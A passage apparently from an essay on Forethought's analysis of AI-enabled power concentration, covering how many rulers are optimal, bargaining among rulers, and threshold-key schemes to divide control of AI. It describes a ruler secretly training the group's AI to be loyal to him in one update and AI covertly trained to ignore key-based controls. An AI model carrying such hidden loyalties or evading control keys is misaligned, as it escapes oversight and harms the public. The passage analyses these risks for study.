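| Number of rulers | Expected value with no destroyers | Expected value if 1 person in 100,000 is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | Less than 0.01% |

With destroyers this common, the best number of rulers is about 15,000. Forethought guesses that between 1 person in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million is a destroyer, and so estimates that the best number is about 10,000. It gives this risk less weight than the benefits of diversity because it doubts that one person could do so much damage without others noticing and stopping it.

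Bargaining is a reason to have even more rulers. Suppose each ruler most wants monuments to himself, but values a dollar spent on something everyone likes at 2% of a dollar spent on his monuments. If 100 rulers agree to spend a dollar each on the shared good, each gets something he values as much as $2 of monuments for his $1. With 10 rulers, each would get only 20 cents' worth, so they would build monuments instead. Forethought thinks such deals keep getting easier as the number of rulers grows, up to about a million, which is why its overall estimate runs from 10,000 to a million.

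These results depend heavily on guesses. Forethought thinks bodhisattvas could be as common as 1 person in 4 or as rare as 1 in a million. Ten rulers would reach almost 50% if bodhisattvas and their rivals each made up a quarter of the population, but even 10,000 rulers would reach only 1% if each group made up a millionth. In the model, a happy galaxy of easygoers is also worth almost nothing, so a low score doesn't mean that anyone would suffer.

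Members of real ruling groups are also far more alike than people picked at random, as Forethought acknowledges. For example, people who seized power together might all have worked at the same AI company. If 10,000 members of one party had only ten different outlooks among them, they would count as roughly ten rulers and score 0.1%.

In this model, ten rulers are barely better than one, so the main argument for a small group is that its members can restrain and correct one another. Forethought expects rulers to reflect better on their values if they mix with equals who disagree with them, and thinks a few dozen rulers would be enough to provide most of that benefit.

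### What AI would do to the members' threat

Leaders used to fear their colleagues because soldiers and officials might follow a colleague instead. Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy Part I* describes research by Leber and coauthors on how an old guard of senior figures can restrain an autocrat, partly through networks of patronage and loyalty. A minister's loyal officials would give him little power once AI did their work. If one member of the group controlled the AI systems that defended and policed the country, the others could not credibly threaten him. They might keep their titles and votes, as Politburo members did under Stalin, but only as long as he let them.

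One member could also take control much faster than in past ruling groups. Stalin needed most of the 1920s to defeat his rivals, who had several chances to stop him. A member who oversaw the training of the group's AI could make it secretly loyal to himself in a single update.

To prevent this, members could divide control technically. For example, they could design their AI to carry out a major order only if at least four of seven members approve it with separate cryptographic keys. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, uses a similar safeguard. It needs at least three of a group of seven trusted people present to use the master key that protects the domain name system.

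Such a system could bind its members more firmly than any pact within a past junta. To stop the others by force, an Argentine commander would have needed his troops to obey him and might have had to fight theirs, whereas a member with a key could refuse to use it. A leader would also find it harder to take power gradually, because taking over a colleague's ministry wouldn't give him the colleague's key.

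But the keys would be useless if someone had secretly trained the AI to ignore them. Most members couldn't check this themselves, so they would have to rely on engineers or other AI systems, which a colleague might also have corrupted. A leader could also threaten his colleagues until he had four keys, or promise three of them a share of what the others had. The four could then vote to change the rules, much as Stalin defeated his rivals by finding a majority against each in turn.

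The members of a ruling group would probably have to divide control before they took power. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that regimes founded by rebels last because their leaders have to hand real authority to their top commanders during a long war. After victory, the commanders' history of working together makes a deal to share power credible. A leader whose machines did the fighting wouldn't have to hand authority to anyone, so his colleagues would need to insist on their share of control while he still depended on them for money, engineers or political support.

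Divided control would protect the members from one another but not necessarily protect anyone else. Argentina's commanders would all have used their keys to approve the killing. A group could protect the public better by giving some of the keys to a court or an elected assembly, whose approval would then be required for the use of force. But this would make the group depend on outsiders again, so most groups probably wouldn't agree to it unless someone could still make them.
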